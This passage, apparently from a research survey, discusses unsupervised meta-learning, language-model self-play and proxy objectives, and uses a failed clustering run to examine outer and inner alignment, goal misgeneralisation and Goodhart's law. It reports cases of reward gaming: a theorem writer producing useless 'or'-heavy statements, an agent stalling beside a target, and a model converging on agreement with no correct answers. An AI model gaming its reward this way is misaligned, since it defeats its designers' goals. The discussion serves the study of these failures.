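and the squared distance typically changes by only about 5%. A procedure that gives a query the label of similar support images would therefore work on any scrambling, and on clothing too. Kirsch and colleagues did not establish which procedure their transformer had learned, but it must rely on something that scrambling preserves.

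The two-feature model shows the difference from colour clusters exactly. Its images lie at the four corners of a square, and a colour task separates the left corners from the right ones. If the program rotates the whole square by a random angle in each task, practice on colour tasks includes practice on shape, because a quarter turn makes a colour task identical to a shape task. In terms of task-diversity theory, the smallest eigenvalue ν̃ rises from 0 to ½.

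This works because colour and shape vary equally. If colour varied three times as much, the corners would form a rectangle, and the labels would follow its long side at every angle. A network could then learn to find the direction of greatest variation and still fail on shape. Backgrounds make up most of the pixels in many photographs, so scrambling alone might not make tasks built from colour clusters transfer. Kirsch and colleagues didn't test this, because they used MNIST's human labels throughout. Scrambling the images in tasks made from the ACAI clusters would test it.

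The number of tasks cannot explain the difference, since Hsu and colleagues used far more than 8,192 in their main experiments on photographs.

General learning was also slow to appear. In one run the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. Using the same label order for part of each batch removed this plateau, apparently because it let the network start by memorising something easy. The meta-learner in the ACAI experiment, by contrast, mastered its tasks quickly. The two systems differ too much to compare directly, but fast progress on generated tasks is not evidence that the tasks are good.

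### Synthetic tables

Some models for tabular data train entirely on synthetic datasets. Kirsch and colleagues mention prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which learned to learn on small tables, and TabPFN, which extends the method to larger ones. TabPFN's generator draws random causal models, in which some columns are computed from others, and samples simple models more often than complicated ones.

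The practice tables are all synthetic, so transfer depends on whether real tables contain the kinds of relationship that the generator produces. The people who design the generator assume that they do, much as people choose the alterations in UMTRA. If that assumption is wrong, generating more tables would not correct it.

### Agents that invent their own goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. A task is a reward function, such as one that gives a reward for reaching a certain place. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) asked which tasks an agent should practise when it has access to the environment but not to the rewards it will face.

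They start with an agent that explores until it finds a goal and then returns to it in every later episode. If exploration ends an episode in state s with probability ρ(s), finding a goal there takes 1/ρ(s) episodes on average. If the goal is in state s with probability p(s), the average search takes

Σ p(s) / ρ(s)

episodes. When p is known, the best ρ(s) is proportional to √p(s). When p is unknown, Gupta and colleagues minimise the worst case, and the best choice is to explore all states equally. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and ten of them come up 90% of the time.

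| How the agent explores | Episodes to find a common goal | Episodes to find a rare goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 goals equally | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to √p | 20 | 180 | 36 |
| Only the ten common goals | 10 | Never finds it | Infinite |

Knowing the downstream tasks cuts the average search by almost two-thirds, but exploring only some goals makes the others unreachable. Practising on colour clusters is like the case in the last row, except that the practised goals don't include even the common ones.

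An agent can practise all goals equally by maximising the mutual information between a hidden number z and its final state. This gives each z its own final state and spreads these states evenly over the environment. In practice, Gupta and colleagues used DIAYN, which trains a policy to behave differently for each z and a classifier D to predict z from the state. They then used each z to define a task with the reward log D(z | s) and trained on these tasks with MAML.

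The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and stays the same between practice and later use, and that the agent keeps no memory of failed searches. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that we should not expect a completely generic way of proposing tasks to help with real ones, but argue that the environment's fixed dynamics provide the missing information. For example, an agent that has learned to move its legs can use that skill for any destination.

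A collection of images has no such dynamics. Treating every possible labelling of the images as equally likely would produce random partitions, and MAML performed worse after training on those than with no meta-training.

Gupta and colleagues tested three simulated bodies, which were a point that moves in a plane, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". On all three, agents that had practised on DIAYN's tasks learned new tasks faster than agents starting from scratch. On the point and the cheetah, they soon caught up with agents that had practised on hand-designed tasks, but on the ant the hand-designed tasks remained better. Hand-designed tasks of the wrong kind often did worse than DIAYN's.

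Even rewards from a classifier with random weights helped in the point and ant environments. These rewards are less arbitrary than random image labels because the classifier still computes them from the state, so the agent can discover which states give high reward and return to them.

### Navigation from images

Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to agents that receive only images. The team included all three authors of the CACTUs paper. Their method alternates between clustering the agent's past trajectories and training the agent on tasks made from the clusters. For cluster z the reward is

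r(s) = λ log q(s | z) − log q(s)

where q is the probability that the cluster model gives to a state. The first term pays the agent for reaching states typical of the cluster, and the second for reaching states that are rare overall. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

They chose a clustering method modelled on DeepCluster over one based on reconstruction, because reconstruction treats all pixels equally. When a classifier alone defined the tasks, the agent drifted towards a few behaviours that were easy to tell apart, and its learning transferred less well.

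One test used ViZDoom, a research environment based on the video game Doom, in which the agent had to walk to a particular object in a room. Given four episodes to work out which object earned the reward, the agent succeeded in up to 71% of tests in a fixed room and 59% in rooms with random objects. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed over 100 times as much experience to do as well on a single object.

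The agent also sometimes identified the target object but then stalled in front of it, collecting the reward for being close. Jabri and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the mismatch between practice and test tasks, which they consider unavoidable. The test reward may also have contributed, since it rewarded the agent for being near the object while the success rate counted only arrivals. Further training on the test reward helped, and took fewer samples than learning from scratch.

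Transfer was weaker for a simulated robot arm that had to push an object to a goal. The scene was visually simpler, and Jabri and colleagues suspect a larger gap between the practice tasks and tasks about the object. They add that the features that best distinguish images may not be the ones relevant to a task. They also warn that their training objective is not guaranteed to correlate with performance on test tasks, so users need some form of validation to decide when to stop training.

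### Programming puzzles checked by Python

Language models can write their own training problems, and researchers have measured the effect on problems written by people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model both to propose programming puzzles and to solve them. There are three kinds of puzzle:

- predict the output of a program from its input
- find an input that produces a given output
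- write a program that fits a set of examples.

The last kind is a small learning task, because the model receives half of the examples and has to get the hidden half right.

Python runs each proposed program, rejects those that fail or give different outputs on two runs, and checks the solver's answers. The proposer's reward is 1 − r, where r is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, except that the reward is 0 when r is 0. This favours hard puzzles that the solver can sometimes solve. The next table gives average scores on outside benchmarks, three for code and six for mathematics.

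| Model | Code, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The two Qwen models also kept improving beyond 200 training steps on tests of the same kind as the practice puzzles, while a smaller model levelled off. The Qwen models' scores on these tests and on outside tests therefore rose together.

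Zhao and colleagues stress that comparable models trained on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. That comparison makes their method look better than it should, because four of those six models started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the same 7-billion-parameter Coder model as theirs gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than the 15.2 points gained from self-written puzzles.

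Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, questioned whether such gains reflect new ability. They compared trained and untrained models, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the untrained models did slightly better with many, though the latter difference was not statistically significant.

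If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100. Raising the rate to 60% is a large gain for a single attempt but makes almost no difference over 100. Chae and colleagues, who tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, argue that self-play cannot reach solutions to which the original model gives no probability. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice self-play is limited by how rarely the original model produces a solution.

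### Questions without an answer key

Python cannot check an answer to a mathematical question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's own answers instead. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If a share p of the answers agrees with the label, the question-writer earns

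1 − 2|p − ½|

less a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree. Only questions with three to seven agreeing answers go into the solver's training set.

After three rounds, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.57 to 49.93, compared with 50.55 from training on human-labelled problems. Its average on three general reasoning tests rose from 26.34 to 31.15.

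The quality of the labels fell throughout. In a separate analysis, Huang and colleagues compared the labels with answers from Gemini, a stronger model.

| Round | Labels that were correct | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.12 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.52 |

The score kept rising until half of the labels were wrong and then dropped below its first-round level. Models of every size eventually got worse. The smallest peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were still correct, so label errors alone do not explain the decline. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on data it wrote itself also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

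Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. Four common training signals, including the variety of the generated text, fluctuated but did not predict the decline.

They propose another signal, which compares each round's questions and answers with those of the round before. A small language model learns to predict the text of round t − 1, and the signal is how much worse it predicts the text of round t. If the small model fits perfectly, this equals

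Cₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁)

where pₜ is the distribution of the text in round t, H its entropy and KL a measure of how far the two distributions differ. In their run Cₜ reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak. They report the same pattern for five other methods.

The signal measures novelty, though, so a stream of new but irrelevant questions would keep it above zero. It can also reach zero while the questions are still changing, if they become less varied.

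Variety is also hard to measure. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that questions a model writes for itself can differ in wording but require the same reasoning skills, and that penalizing repetition within a batch doesn't stop old questions from returning in later rounds.

### Full agreement and no correct answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of a practice score diverging from real accuracy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of programs it had written. In some runs they rewarded correct answers, and in others they rewarded each of 16 answers for agreeing with the rest. They also trained with and without a filter that admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs never give ambiguous results.

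| Reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct answers | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Correct answers | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In the last row, the Python model's answers agreed almost perfectly within about 200 steps, but almost none were correct. Its reward was already close to the maximum, so training had little room to increase it. The model also got worse at writing code and at finding inputs for programs.

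Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding correctness. But the filter also brings in outside information, because it runs every program. R-Zero has no equivalent filter for questions in ordinary language.

They also admitted some of the rejected programs. With 5% admitted, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the practice problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. With 40% admitted, held-out accuracy was 0.4%. A broader average over several kinds of problem was still 32.9% at that point, slightly above its starting value, so the collapse would not have been visible from that average alone.

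A model rewarded for agreement can raise its score by converging on any answer, regardless of the question. This differs from the failure with the ACAI clusters, whose labels depended on the images.

### Correct but useless problems

A closer parallel to uninformative clusters is a practice problem that has a correct solution and the right difficulty but teaches nothing useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports such problems in formal mathematics. One copy of a model tried to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof, while a second copy wrote easier theorems for practice.

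The writer learned to write needlessly complicated statements when its reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded. More than 80% of them eventually ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". These theorems were hard enough to earn the reward, and Lean could confirm the proofs, but they did not help the solver with the target theorems.

The remedy was to add information about the target. The writer received an unsolved theorem and had to write a simpler relative of it, and a third copy of the model, the Guide, scored the result for relevance and clarity. Bailey and colleagues estimate that this raises by 7% the share of target theorems that the system would eventually prove, compared with reinforcement learning on the targets alone. People also inspected generated problems over a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found.

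After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of long practice than of the two models' relative ability.

### Where the analogy with meta-learning stops

A meta-learner's downstream score measures how well it learns from a support set. The language models in these experiments are trained to solve problems, and most of their tests provide no examples to learn from. Better scores therefore show that problem-solving skill has transferred, not that the models have become better at learning.

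Another difference is that the language models had already trained on large amounts of human text, including mathematics and code, while the networks of Hsu and colleagues had to learn every feature they needed from the generated tasks. The results of Chae and colleagues suggest that practice can make language models use their existing knowledge more reliably, even if the problems contain little that is new.

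Practice scores also mean different things in the two settings. Accuracy on cluster tasks rises as the meta-learner masters them, because the clusters stay fixed. R-Zero's question-writer is trained to write questions on which half of the solver's answers agree, and it makes them harder as the solver improves. The solver from the first round scored 59% on that round's questions but only 47% on those from the third. A practice score could therefore stay flat while the solver gets better or worse, and only a test on a fixed set of outside problems can show which is happening.

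## What does the failure show about proxies and goals?

In the ACAI run, the meta-learner did what its training rewarded. The fault lay in the generated tasks, which were the last in a chain of proxies for the real goal. The case is therefore an example of a badly chosen objective. Goodhart's law and goal misgeneralisation, two better-known accounts of misdirected training, don't fit it nearly as well.

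### The chain of stand-ins

At each stage, the method improved something it could measure in place of something it could not measure without labels.

| Stage | What training improved | What it stood in for | Result in the ACAI run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Pixel error | A useful description of the image | The embedding favoured background colour and pose |
| Clustering | Distance between embeddings | Membership of human classes | The clusters followed the same properties |
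| Meta-learning | Accuracy on generated tasks | Accuracy on downstream tasks | High accuracy, no use downstream |

The method probably lost most of the information about objects at the first stage, though k-means may also have discarded some that the embedding still held. Nothing at either stage indicated the loss, because autoencoders with equal reconstruction error can differ widely in how well their embeddings identify objects, and k-means returns clusters whatever the embedding contains.

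The third stage could not reveal the loss either. Let Y be the human class of an image, Z its embedding and C its cluster. Since k-means computes C from Z alone, a basic result of information theory gives

I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information. For example, identifying one of miniImageNet's 64 training classes takes six bits. If an embedding holds half a bit about the class, the clusters hold at most half a bit, and possibly none. A meta-learner can score 100% on the generated tasks in either case.

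The meta-learner works from the photographs, so it could learn what the clusters ignore, but the generated tasks do not reward it for doing so. The failure at the first stage may have made the third stage easier, because clusters based on background colour are simpler to learn than clusters based on many kinds of object.

### Was meta-learning closer to the goal?

Hsu and colleagues called earlier unsupervised objectives, such as reconstruction, "only a rough proxy for downstream performance". They presented their method as an alternative whose objective takes account of how people will use the result. Meta-learning does this in one respect, since it rewards learning from a few examples, which the downstream tasks also require.

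The main experiments support the claim for embeddings that gave reasonable clusters. The table compares a linear classifier fitted to each embedding with MAML trained on clusters of the same embedding.

| Downstream tasks | Embedding | Linear classifier | MAML on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | ACAI | 61.08% | 68.84% |
| Omniglot, 5-way 1-shot | BiGAN | 48.28% | 58.18% |
| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | DeepCluster | 29.44% | 39.90% |
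| miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | BiGAN | 27.08% | 36.24% |
| CelebA, 2-way 5-shot | DeepCluster | 59.57% | 73.79% |
| CelebA, 2-way 5-shot | BiGAN | 58.44% | 74.98% |

Meta-learning added between 8 and 17 points. On Omniglot and miniImageNet, the embedding that worked better with a linear classifier also produced better practice tasks. The embeddings' ranking changed only on CelebA, where the differences were about one point. The new objective thus made better use of an embedding, but its results still depended on the embedding's quality.

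That dependence weakens the claim. The objective matches the goal in form, but the content of the tasks comes from an embedding trained with one of the older objectives. Hsu and colleagues say that meta-learning with human labels shifts effort from designing algorithms to designing tasks. People then choose training tasks that resemble the tests. In CACTUs, the embedding determines the tasks instead, so the method still relies on a rough proxy at an earlier stage.

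They also suggest that clusters could be better than human labels if the labels came from misaligned tasks, but they did not test this. They ask for examples of datasets and tasks on which their method fails. The ACAI run is one, although its failure depended on the embedding as well as the dataset.

### Did the network have an objective of its own?

A trained system might also go wrong by pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. When training produces an optimiser, they call the criterion used in training the base objective and the optimiser's own criterion the mesa-objective.

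A system can therefore depart from what its designers want in two places. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the designers' goal and the base objective, and the inner alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

In the ACAI run, the base objective was a low loss on the query sets of generated tasks, and the network achieved it. But that objective differed from the researchers' goal, so this was an outer alignment failure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this kind of failure goal misspecification.

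There is no sign of an inner alignment failure, which would require an optimiser with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything, and that image classifiers generally do not optimise anything either.

MAML is less simple because its inner loop runs gradient descent, which is an optimiser. But its programmers wrote that loop and chose its objective, the loss on the support set. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as meta-optimisation, in which optimisation is the system's assigned task. They are concerned with optimisers that arise because search happens to help with some other task, and they consider networks that learn their own learning algorithm the closest existing examples. The transformer that Kirsch and colleagues trained on scrambled digits might be one, though it is unknown whether it performs any search.

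### Was it goal misgeneralisation?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

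Another of their experiments used the same two features as the two-feature model, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour instead of shape. The training reward was correct but ambiguous, since the line's colour and shape both identified the target. Tasks made from colour clusters don't have this ambiguity, because colour determines the labels.

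Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, state two conditions that the ACAI run can be tested against. The feedback in training must be correct, and the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally call a system capable if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning from scratch, to do the task well.

The ACAI run met neither condition. Its labels followed background colour and pose, so the feedback was wrong for the intended goal. Its prior did not help with downstream tasks, even after the fifty gradient steps that MAML takes on a support set, which are the kind of quick tuning Shah and colleagues mean. By their definition, this was a capability generalisation failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term capability misgeneralisation for acting incompetently outside the training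 distribution.

The word "incompetently" may not fit, because on a downstream task the network may still have sorted the photographs competently by background. Its answers would then be consistent with an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning. The experiment in which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues joined handwritten digits to photographs is a better image-classification example of goal misgeneralisation, because its labels were correct.

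More varied examples can help when the reward is correct but ambiguous, as placing the coins randomly did, but more tasks from the same colour clusters would not help.

### Goodhart's law

People often summarise Goodhart's law by saying that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give a more precise definition in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, where a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants.

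| Variant | How the relationship breaks | Does it fit the ACAI run? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects noise | Poorly: the error was systematic |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches conditions in which the earlier relationship no longer holds | Partly: pixel error suited handwriting but not photographs |
| Causal | Intervening to raise the proxy changes its connection to the goal | Poorly: there is no sign of an earlier connection on these tasks |
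| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the proxy | No: there was no such agent |

The extremal variant comes closest, but the researchers, not optimisation, moved the system from handwriting to photographs by switching datasets. The case is therefore more like applying a rule of thumb where it does not hold.

A numerical example shows the difference between a proxy that was wrong from the start and one that breaks down. Suppose each candidate system has a true value G, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and we keep only candidates whose measured score M exceeds a threshold. The table shows the average true value of the candidates we keep.

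| How the score relates to the true value | M > 1 | M > 2 | M > 3 | M > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G plus normal noise of the same size | 0.92 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 2.68 |
| G, but 1% of candidates get 10 extra points by error | 1.43 | 1.64 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Unrelated to G | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row is regressional Goodhart, where the true value falls short of the score but stricter selection still helps. In the second row, selection helps at first, but beyond a certain point almost every candidate that passes has benefited from the error. The ACAI clusters seem to belong in the last row, where the proxy was never useful.

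El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Hsu and colleagues' description of the ACAI run is not enough to tell which version applies.

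Plotting downstream accuracy during training would show which kind of proxy this was. If accuracy rose before it fell, stopping early would help. Downstream accuracy only falls in the two-feature model, but in a real network it could rise briefly while the early layers learn something generally useful. The later fall would then be a small Goodhart effect.

### Proxies that fail late: pre-training loss

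Language models provide measured examples of a proxy that works well and then fails. Developers first pre-train a model to predict large amounts of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen examples. They often judge pre-training by its loss, assuming that a better base model will also be better after fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), using successive versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version. It did about as well as a version trained on half as much text. The 7-billion-parameter models showed no such decline up to 3 trillion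 tokens.

The explanation Springer and colleagues offer is that longer pre-training makes a model more fragile. They analyse a two-layer linear network that learns its strongest features first. Suppose that d is the width of the network and that someone adds random noise with variance γ² to every weight after training. In the idealised case, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the expected loss by

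(2dγ² − σ)σ

Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but the weights that encode it amplify the noise, which adds 2dγ²σ. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.24, while one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, both would have lowered it. Pre-training learns the weaker features last, so the loss with noise falls and then rises, while the loss that developers measure keeps falling.

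Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than noise does, but a similar argument applies. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from a small change Δ to the weights as

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H describes the curvature of the pre-training loss. Two models can have the same loss and very different curvature. They used a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Compared with a standard optimiser, it gave a similar or worse base loss, but up to 80% less forgetting. In one 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

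The reason curvature grows is less clear. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this growth mainly to the gradual reduction of the learning rate (the step size) during pre-training. In one 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting rose suddenly when the rate began to fall, but they say their evidence does not prove causation. In Springer and colleagues' smaller controlled experiments, the learning rate ended at zero for every model, yet models trained on more text were still more fragile. The final learning rate therefore cannot explain everything, although longer schedules also include more steps at low rates.

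Choosing settings by pre-training loss can cause a similar error. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step.

| Model and tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest pre-training loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters, 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
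| Llama-2, 1 billion, 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion, 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion, 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion, 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The loss was still useful for catching large mistakes, since a weight decay of 10 could make it much worse. It was less reliable for choosing among good settings. Similarly, *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that a wide model with 64 layers had a clearly lower training loss than a narrower one with 256 layers, but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

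None of this makes pre-training loss a bad proxy overall. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline with seven models that had lower validation loss, and all seven had higher average accuracy. The most accurate model had the third-lowest loss, but the individual benchmarks were too noisy to rank the models precisely. These results are consistent with a good proxy that has some error, and no comparable evidence exists for accuracy on the ACAI tasks.

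### Checking closer to the goal

A proxy can also miss temporary changes. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models arithmetic questions after examples whose answers happened to form the sequence 1, 2, 3. A model could calculate the next answer or continue the sequence. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, while its results on common benchmarks stayed stable.

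Wen and colleagues used a set of such tests to pick one strong and one weak checkpoint. After further training on mathematics, the strong checkpoint, taken at 4.5 trillion tokens, scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the weak one, taken at 4.9 trillion, scored 29.8%.

The developers of a 30-billion-parameter model judged its checkpoints by fine-tuning them briefly. *No Second Run* (2026) explains that pre-training aims to leave room for later improvement, which no single score measures, and that rankings by base score do not reliably hold after fine-tuning. In the paper's comparison with three other models, however, the finished model ranked second both before and after identical fine-tuning.

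Replacing one indirect measure with another may not be enough. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) finds that pre-training loss fell with scale but downstream results varied by task, and that a measure of curvature did not reliably predict those results either. It recommends testing checkpoints on a small validation set from the target task. For a meta-learner trained on clusters, that set would be a few hundred labelled images.

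### How far the case generalises

The ACAI run is a single observation, reported without figures. MAML's network for these photographs has about 33,000 weights, and OLMo-1B has roughly 30,000 times as many. The case therefore gives no estimate of how often or how badly larger systems fail in this way.

A larger network trained on the same clusters would still need outside information about which differences matter, though it might keep more unused information about objects that later training could recover.

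The case is also weak evidence about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that such systems may be more dangerous than incompetent ones, because they can use their abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. A classifier that sorts animals by background has no abilities it could use this way.

Even careful measurements on existing systems may not extend to stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models trained against a learned stand-in for human judgement. According to the paper, adversarial Goodhart effects were not expected because these models could not manipulate the proxy, and the scaling laws may break down for models that can.
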